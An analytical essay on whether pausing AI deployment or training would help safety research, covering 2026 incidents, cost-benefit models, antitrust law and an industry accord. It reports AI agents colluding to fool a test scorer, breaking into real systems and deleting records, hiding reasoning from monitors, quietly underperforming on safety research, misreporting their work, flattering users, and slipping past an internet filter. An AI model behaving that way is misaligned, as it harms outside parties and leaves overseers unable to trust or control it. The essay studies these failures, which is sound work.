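People who want to keep models on sale often say that some failures appear only in public use. Microsoft made this claim in February 2023, a week after it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Users had already found that the chatbot could turn hostile in long conversations, and the company wrote that it could improve such a product only by having people use it. If Microsoft was right, a halt on public deployment would end some of the research that might justify lifting it. The best-documented failures since then only partly support the claim, because firms found some of the worst in their own experiments.

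### A fault that users found

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged rash decisions. Users posted examples online over the weekend, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI explained the mistake that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had combined several changes that each looked helpful on their own, including a new training reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and together the changes weakened an older reward that had limited flattery. Results from automated tests and a small user trial looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release tests didn't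 cover sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and the company gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' concerns.

The episode is good evidence that companies can learn from their users. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which is hard to discover in a laboratory. But the episode is much weaker evidence that OpenAI had to release the update to find the fault. Testers had sensed the problem beforehand, and in 2023 Anthropic researchers published ways to measure sycophancy. Data from users had also helped to cause the fault. The people in the trial liked the flattering version, so a company that relies on its customers to find mistakes will be slow to find the ones they like.

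A halt on new releases would have kept this update from the public. OpenAI could still have learned most of the lesson from a smaller group. It later said it would let volunteers try some models before launch and treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch.

### Faults that firms found in their own tests

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, many of them about ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually working on unsolvable problems that the test's creators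 had included by accident.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the agents ran with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full abilities. This made the test more dangerous than ordinary use of a finished product, and more revealing.

Anthropic's failures were smaller but similar. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

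| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code in a public software library, from which 15 outside systems installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
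| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to end its task |

Anthropic found all four cases by searching its own records and did not need a customer to expose them. In July, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, it found the fourth among transcripts the first scan had missed, about seven months after the incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

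Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, adding clearer signs that the outside systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

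Researchers could do this work because they had the complete record and could rerun the same model under different conditions. Public use doesn't normally provide either. A customer whose agent deletes a file sees the result, and perhaps a summary of the model's reasoning, but can't restart the model from its state an hour before the deletion.

Outside testers have found similar faults without relying on public use. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was deliberately given internet access in the institute's test, so a configuration mistake can't explain that incident.

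These cases weaken the argument that firms must release products to learn how they fail. They equally weaken the argument for halting only public release, because the agents were all being tested and the people harmed were outsiders who hadn't bought anything. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that checks before sale make sense for cars and children's toys because the main danger is to the buyer. But a model that can break into other people's computers endangers those people as soon as someone runs it with a connection to the outside.

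Anthropic still thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also reports that the safeguards on one of its commercial models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. If so, customers would probably not have found these faults for a long time, and a firm that learned only from customers would have had no warning until someone removed or bypassed the safeguards.

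### Models that may never go on sale

By the autumn, some people inside the leading firms doubted that their newest models could ever be released safely. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the firms' internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

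Mills's sources disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable. Others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another suggestion is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products built with them in fields such as science and mathematics.

Two dozen anonymous sources are a small share of the people who work on AI at these companies, and outsiders can't inspect the models the sources describe. But their account fits what executives have said publicly. In August Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

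An Anthropic spokesperson gave Mills the best short objection to keeping models unreleased: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July attack had already shown this. The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, which raises questions about Anthropic's own practice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described a "Model 2" that staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, with no plan to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell, so the lack of a release doesn't show that the company thought it dangerous. Staff's use of the model illustrates how much work an AI model can do inside a company without public access.

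### Whether a model unfit for the public is fit for research

In *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), Jacob Brinton proposes closing this gap by restricting AI companies to publicly released models in their internal research and development. He used METR's data to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public on each day from late February to late September 2026. The employees' models led by an average of about five points on the capability index in the data. Brinton thinks this lead hides progress from the public and needlessly intensifies the race between companies. His rule would let companies keep earning money and, he believes, let the United States keep its lead over China, but he concedes that it wouldn't slow AI down enough by itself.

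*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a related argument about a company that uses an AI system to build a stronger one while the public still has only older models. If the system is misaligned, it could influence its successor when few people are in a position to notice. If it isn't, the handful of people who control it could gain extreme power. The essay tentatively advises delaying public deployment only if the company also slows its development and internal deployment.

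The best answer to Brinton is that the public includes criminals. It might be acceptable to give fifty vetted biologists a model that is very good at designing viruses, but not to give it to a billion strangers. OpenAI follows this logic when it adds protections against misuse before releasing a model to the public.

Brinton's rule could even encourage hasty releases. A company that wanted to use its new model for research would first have to release it to everyone, including people who would use it to attack hospitals. The rule would also need an exception for safety researchers, who have to study a dangerous model before anyone decides whether to release it. Companies could stretch that exception, because they often learn how to improve a model from experiments on how to control it.

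But this answer works only when a company withholds a model because customers might misuse it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did more than people asked and misreported what it had done. Those faults are at least as serious in a research assistant. An agent that oversteps in a customer's files may ruin a week's work, but one that oversteps while helping to train the next model could pass its faults on to that model, and employees who rely on its reports wouldn't know. In such cases Brinton is right that the company should apply the same standard to internal use, or a stricter one.

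A narrower version of his rule would therefore depend on why a company is holding a model back. Close supervision of vetted staff may be enough if the danger comes from users, but if it comes from the model's own conduct, the company should also restrict what the model does inside the company until there is evidence that its conduct has improved. A weakness of this version is that the company would decide which reason to give.

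### Whether training carries over to new situations

Most research on these faults aims to make models behave well in situations their training did not include. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) reported a success in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May. They trained older Claude models on different kinds of material, then tested them on fictional dilemmas in which the model itself could misbehave. In one kind of material, a person described an ethical problem and the model learned to help them think it through. Training on this material reduced misbehaviour in the test to about zero, even though the model gave advice in training and had to act in the test.

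Training the model directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but did not improve its results in separate audits. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well did help, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. This is probably because near-copies of a test mostly teach a model to pass that test, while explanations of why an action is right are useful in many situations.

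Companies can apply this finding without exposing the public to anything. But the experiments used older models, and a score near zero on fictional dilemmas is weaker evidence if a model can detect that they are fictional.

Anthropic's work after its four incidents had similar results with newer models. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning in a test kept out of that training.

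A fall from 80% to 30% is substantial but hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might convince themselves that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic also couldn't identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning, so it can't be sure that it has removed it.

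Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026 for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some training carries over. But together, the two findings make a safety case harder to write. A developer can try several kinds of training and keep the one that works best on its tests, but it can't yet predict which kind will still work when a customer gives the model a job that no tester thought of.

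### A model that did worse work on safety

OpenAI staff unexpectedly saw GPT-6 Astra abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles during safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, framing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing, and that it didn't tell anyone it was holding back.

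The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some of the tasks were unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. A company can respond to a refusal by explaining the purpose or giving the job to someone else, but it can't respond to poor work that looks like an honest attempt, which OpenAI's monitors mostly missed.

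An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of task. Researchers who studied only that model would have had no reason to expect one in its successor. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

This finding matters for the plan, which Amodei and others favor, to use AI to speed up alignment research. If an AI assistant quietly does worse work on safety, its overseers may conclude that a good method has failed. They would need matched tasks to notice the difference, because a single weak result looks the same whether the problem was hard or the model held back. Most customers never ask for safety research, so even widespread public use would have been a poor way to find this fault.

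### What researchers can see inside a model

Researchers could worry less about a model's misleading statements if they could read its inner workings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team looks for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that his field would need new techniques of this kind to keep up.

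In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues asked three open-weight models to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes to produce each token, and averaged them for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran along one direction, with helpful professionals towards one end and fantastical characters towards the other. The models' ordinary assistant persona was close to the professional end.

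The models drifted away from that end when users talked about their emotional troubles or asked about the nature of the AI, but stayed near it in conversations about coding. The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to give harmful replies, so the researchers could get some warning of trouble by measuring the drift inside the model.

They also tried to prevent the drift. Let h be the model's activations at some point, v a direction of length one that points towards the assistant persona, and τ the lowest reading that counts as normal. The software then replaces h with

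$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot v)\, v$$

The current reading is h · v. If the lowest normal reading is 5 and the current one is 3, the software adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. If the current reading is 7, the software changes nothing. The team tested this method on requests that try to get harmful answers by having the model adopt a different character. The method cut harmful replies by about half without lowering the models' scores on standard tests of ability.

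This is better than an ordinary safety test in one respect, because the researchers identified something inside the model, changed it, and saw the behaviour change as expected. But about half of the harmful replies remained, and the models were much weaker than those now on sale. The reading may also be of little use against the failures of July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working hard at a task, not playing ghosts, and a model can do a lot of damage while resembling a diligent professional.

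When Anthropic applied interpretability methods to Mythos 5 after its incident, the evidence was much less clear. It "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. That is a useful clue, but no regulator could base a release decision on it.

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack on site. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. The year's research has given developers several ways to improve a model's behaviour and better tools for investigating failures, but it has done much less to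 help them predict failures.

### What this research needs

All of this work required capable models, but hardly any of it required a product launch. Lu and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download. Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models, and the two companies studied their recent failures with models and records they already had. All of these models and records would still be available to researchers during a halt on public deployment.

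A halt on training would be more restrictive than a halt on deployment. Researchers could study today's models for years, but some faults appear only in later models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, quietly underperformed in a way that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Supporters of a halt on training can fairly reply that researchers wouldn't need to study those faults if the later models were never built.

Research also benefits from data about how people use AI, and the case for public products is stronger here. AI firms' own staff aren't typical users, since they know how the models work, mostly use them to write software, and few ask for personal advice. A small trial also can't reveal a fault that affects one conversation in a million, or harm that builds up over months, such as a lonely user's growing dependence on a chatbot.

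Firms can get some of this information without releasing anything new. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers described one method in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Failures with Production Evaluations*. They took old ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. Models find real conversations harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, and nobody receives the new replies, so they can't harm anyone. The method suits chats better than agents, because when an agent takes a different action from the one recorded, the record doesn't contain the response to it. The method also needs recent conversations, which firms could still collect if they stopped only new releases, but not if they withdrew their existing products.

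Finally, people outside the firms need access to the models. The table shows how each kind of halt would affect all three needs.

| What researchers need | If new releases stop | If existing products go off sale | If training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models | Firms keep their newest ones, and outsiders keep today's products | Firms keep theirs, and outsiders have only open-weight models | Everyone keeps what exists, but stronger models don't appear |
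| Data from use | Continues from existing products | Ends, apart from old records and internal use | Continues |
| Outside access | Outsiders need permission to study newer models | Outsiders need permission to study any model the firms run | Little change |

Public release lets outsiders study a system without anyone's permission. The users who exposed GPT-4o's flattery did so without signing a contract with OpenAI or submitting their findings for approval, which outsiders usually have to do to study unreleased models. For example, OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators write that they disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were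 often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they assessed contained small falsifications by OpenAI's agents.

METR also admits to a conflict of interest that would affect anyone in its position. Its investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but the conflict is a good reason to want investigators who don't need a company's permission.

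A proper investigation also takes longer than six days. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular training runs led to a failure and whether the company's fix would address the cause. That could take weeks or months. Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to this standard. It initially lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

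Amodei wants the evaluators he would place inside AI companies to have this access permanently, and to examine training as well as finished models. He cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and asks governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors. The requirement would matter most during a halt on public release. Without it, the companies would hold nearly all the evidence about whether the halt should end, and would also have the most to gain from ending it.

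## What a halt would cost and whether it would hold

A halt costs something for every month it lasts, and it repays that cost only if the risk falls in the meantime. Let B be the benefit a system would bring in a year, L the harm a catastrophe would do, and T the length of the halt in years. The halt gives up T × B. If it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by Δp, it avoids an expected loss of Δp × L, so it is worthwhile when

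$$\Delta p > \frac{TB}{L}$$

Suppose the system brings 1 unit of benefit a year, a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and the halt lasts one year. The halt is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to less than 4.9%. A year of competent research might well achieve that, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

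| Assumptions | Cut in risk needed to break even (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One year's halt, benefit 1, harm 1,000 | 0.1 |
| The halt lasts five years | 0.5 |
| The public keeps its existing products, so a year's delay costs only 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The worst case is a serious accident that does 100 units of harm | 1 |
| The worst case is extinction, valued at 1,000,000 units | 0.0001 |

A halt "until safety is certain" has no set length, so nobody can say how much would be lost by waiting. Its benefit is limited, because waiting can't remove more risk than there was at the start. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10, the losses from even a halt that removed all of that risk would outweigh the benefit after 100 years.

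Risk is also likely to fall more slowly once researchers have solved the easier problems. If it starts at 5% and falls by a fifth each year, the first year removes a full percentage point and the twelfth removes less than 0.09 points. On the original numbers, it is worth waiting 11 years and then releasing the system with a remaining risk of about 0.4%. Someone who insisted on certainty would keep waiting, giving up just as much each year for smaller and smaller reductions in risk.

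All of this assumes that every firm halts. If the firms that halt account for only half the risk, the halt removes half as much risk at the same cost. If their customers move to a less careful firm, the halt may not reduce risk at all.

### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting concerns self-driving cars. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, who then ran the US road-safety agency, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how two researchers there set out to answer his question.

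Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They tested many assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. The 10% policy saved more lives under nearly all of them in the short term and under all of them in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the difference at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

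In RAND's model, the strict policy fails to catch up because the early cars keep improving after their release. By a rough calculation, if self-driving cars did half of all driving, cars 10% safer would save about 1,760 of those 35,200 lives a year, and cars 90% safer would save about 15,840. Waiting ten years for the safer cars would mean about 17,600 more deaths. If the early cars never improved, the strict policy would make up for those deaths in little more than a year.

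The argument works well for cars because their failures are small and separate. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged and badly hurt one pedestrian in San Francisco. The authorities could still stop the cars, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. General Motors, which owned Cruise, gave up on the service the following year.

If an AI system caused an irreversible catastrophe, regulators would have no opportunity to suspend its permit. Early release is worthwhile because of the improvements that follow, and such a catastrophe could prevent them. Regulators can also eventually measure whether a self-driving car is "10% safer" because they know how often human drivers kill people, but nobody has a comparable figure for an agent that might attack the power grid. RAND's reasoning is a good guide for a chatbot that sometimes gives poor medical advice,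 if its users would otherwise get worse advice or none, but a poor guide for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI catastrophes, now argues that even a catastrophic risk may be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day. He thinks superintelligent AI could cure disease and ageing, so he compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it.

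He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Building it increases life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years, for which there is no evidence beyond the general expectation that a superintelligent system would be very good at medicine. If it added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

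Bostrom's more useful question is how long to wait if safety is improving. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe from an immediate launch, and suppose research lowers it at a steady rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

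If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The formula gives these waits:

| Risk from an immediate launch | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

The longest waits come when progress is moderate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Even then the launch is not safe. When risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is as soon as the chance of killing everyone is down to about 19%.

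The model assumes that 1 person in 40 dies each year, which makes short delays look more harmful than they are. That rate implies about 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. The assumed rate gives the right average remaining lifespan only because far too many people die early on. With a realistic death rate, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year would justify waiting several years rather than eight months.

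Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this astonishing from a philosopher who became known for stressing the value of future generations. In a note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned to cover them too, but that this work "might never get done".

The omission greatly changes the answer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Binder's rule is then to wait about 38 years, until AI risk is just under 1%. Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, when the risk is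 still 19%. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The disagreement about how long to wait is therefore partly about ethics, and safety testing would not settle that part.

Haggstrom also objects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of annihilation in return for living to 1,000, and that nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. I think he is right that life expectancy is a poor measure of what people want. But supporters of a long halt are also making a decision about other people's lives, and they haven't asked the terminally ill for their consent.

 

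In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best policy is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest at that stage because researchers can study the real system. In one version, they also run imperfect tests, and the best policy is conditional release, with an early launch if the results are good and a delay if they are bad. That version assumes riskier systems fail more tests, which may not hold if a system can recognise when it is being tested.

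He doesn't recommend any particular policy, and his argument is about superintelligence. Releasing a coding assistant six months sooner would not extend anyone's life to 1,400 years. For ordinary products, the loss from a halt is whatever benefit their users would go without.

### What Italy's ban on ChatGPT cost

Italy provides one of the few measurements of that loss. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI cut off ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check, and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

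Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change in other European countries over the same days, to cancel out anything that affected all of Europe. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, showed a significant rise in the use of tools for getting around the ban.

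A fall of half is suspiciously large for a product that had been public for only four months. Programmers probably spent some of the lost time looking for a way round the ban, as the two economists also suggest. Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, remained available throughout, so neither study measured the effect of losing every such tool.

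The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence that withdrawing AI products would be ruinous. The workarounds are stronger evidence that people can evade a ban in one country, because an Italian could connect through a server in Switzerland. Connecting through another country wouldn't work if a firm switched a model off everywhere. But a worldwide withdrawal today would affect people who have reorganised their work around these products, which few Italians had done by March 2023.

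The ban at least had a condition for ending it. The authority told OpenAI what to change, OpenAI made enough of the changes, and the service came back within a month. But a safety case for a frontier model is much harder to write than a privacy notice.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has since halted some of its own training twice. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI paused this work because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and many other jobs had to wait until staff had moved them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and customer products continued, according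 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from one another, and to extend its monitoring. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the job if they can't show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false.

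Those changes weren't enough. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run and, on about 25 September, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, as a safety case requires when one of its assumptions turns out to be false.

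OpenAI says the second pause lasted until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company had said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again. Training restarted without live internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* carried the company's announcement on 23 October, about three weeks after the pause ended.

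| | August 2026 | September to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's hacking skills | An agent that reached the live internet |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models |
| How long | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | About six days, and longer for the run that was stopped first |
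| What changed | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No live internet access during frontier training |

OpenAI writes that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no sum. The one ongoing burden it quantifies is monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A firm can keep supplying that much computing power for years without stopping any of its work.

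The public seems to have lost very little. OpenAI presented a range of new products at its developer conference on 29 September, in the middle of the second pause. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A firm with products to sell can evidently afford short halts to training.

The two pauses also clearly lowered one kind of risk, because engineers can find and close a hole in a network within days. But two weeks is far too short to work out why a model tries to get through the hole.

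### Rival firms and antitrust law

A firm that stops alone gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic had just published a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Bostrom sees some merit in a leading firm using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new enforcement authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months. That is long enough for pauses like OpenAI's, but not for the years of research that many supporters of a halt want.

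Work can also shift within a firm. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimate that delaying one large training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if the firm's other research continues. They estimate that making a firm wait 14 days before using each new model in its research would achieve more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The inputs to these estimates are very uncertain, but it is believable that delaying a run would postpone capabilities by less than the length of the delay, because researchers who can't start the run will spend the six weeks improving the methods they will use in it.

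Firms could solve the problem of rivals by agreeing to stop together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Some of the same companies also faced the nonprofits' November suit for failing to stop.

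The subscribers have a difficult case if they can rely only on public statements. Each firm may decide for itself to slow down, even if it expects the others to do the same, and firms may jointly ask the government for a law. But they cannot legally agree with each other to hold back products, and good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that Congress, not the engineers, had to decide whether competition was too dangerous.

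Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whose views the US Chamber of Commerce collected in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for firms to share test results and incident reports, but it is much less likely to protect an agreement to stop selling or training models. An industry-wide halt would therefore need a law or a court order, and antitrust law would not block either.

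### Models whose weights are already public

A law couldn't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta and other companies have since published many models deliberately. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, train it further and remove its safeguards.

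If a halt withdrew existing products such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of their users would move to models with public weights. Criminals would lose little by switching, and their use would escape the monitoring that comes with a model run on its maker's servers. By the break-even calculation, this kind of halt has the highest cost and possibly the smallest reduction in risk.

A halt to training is easier to enforce, because a frontier run needs a huge number of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. But Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so developers might make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended. If the pause lasted long enough, people might be able to run dangerous models on consumer equipment, where no government could control them.

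### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the nearest thing the leading American firms have to a common rule. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the companies' boards. Donald Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

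The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A company could sign it, skip the audits and face no penalty under its terms. Regulators might try to treat a broken public promise as deception, but the promise is so vague that a breach would be hard to prove.

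The accord does not commit anyone to a halt either. Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. It mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Its supporters disagree about how much it settles. Amodei called it "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

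If outside evaluators actually gain access to all six companies, they could one day also check whether each had halted deployment. Without such checks, any firm that stopped would have to take its rivals' word that they had stopped too.

### China and whether to pause before negotiating

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Of his reasons, this one has the most influence in American politics. Trump made a similar point in September when he rejected "putting on brakes" because, he said, the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would keep it that way. Condon reports that earlier that week Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety.

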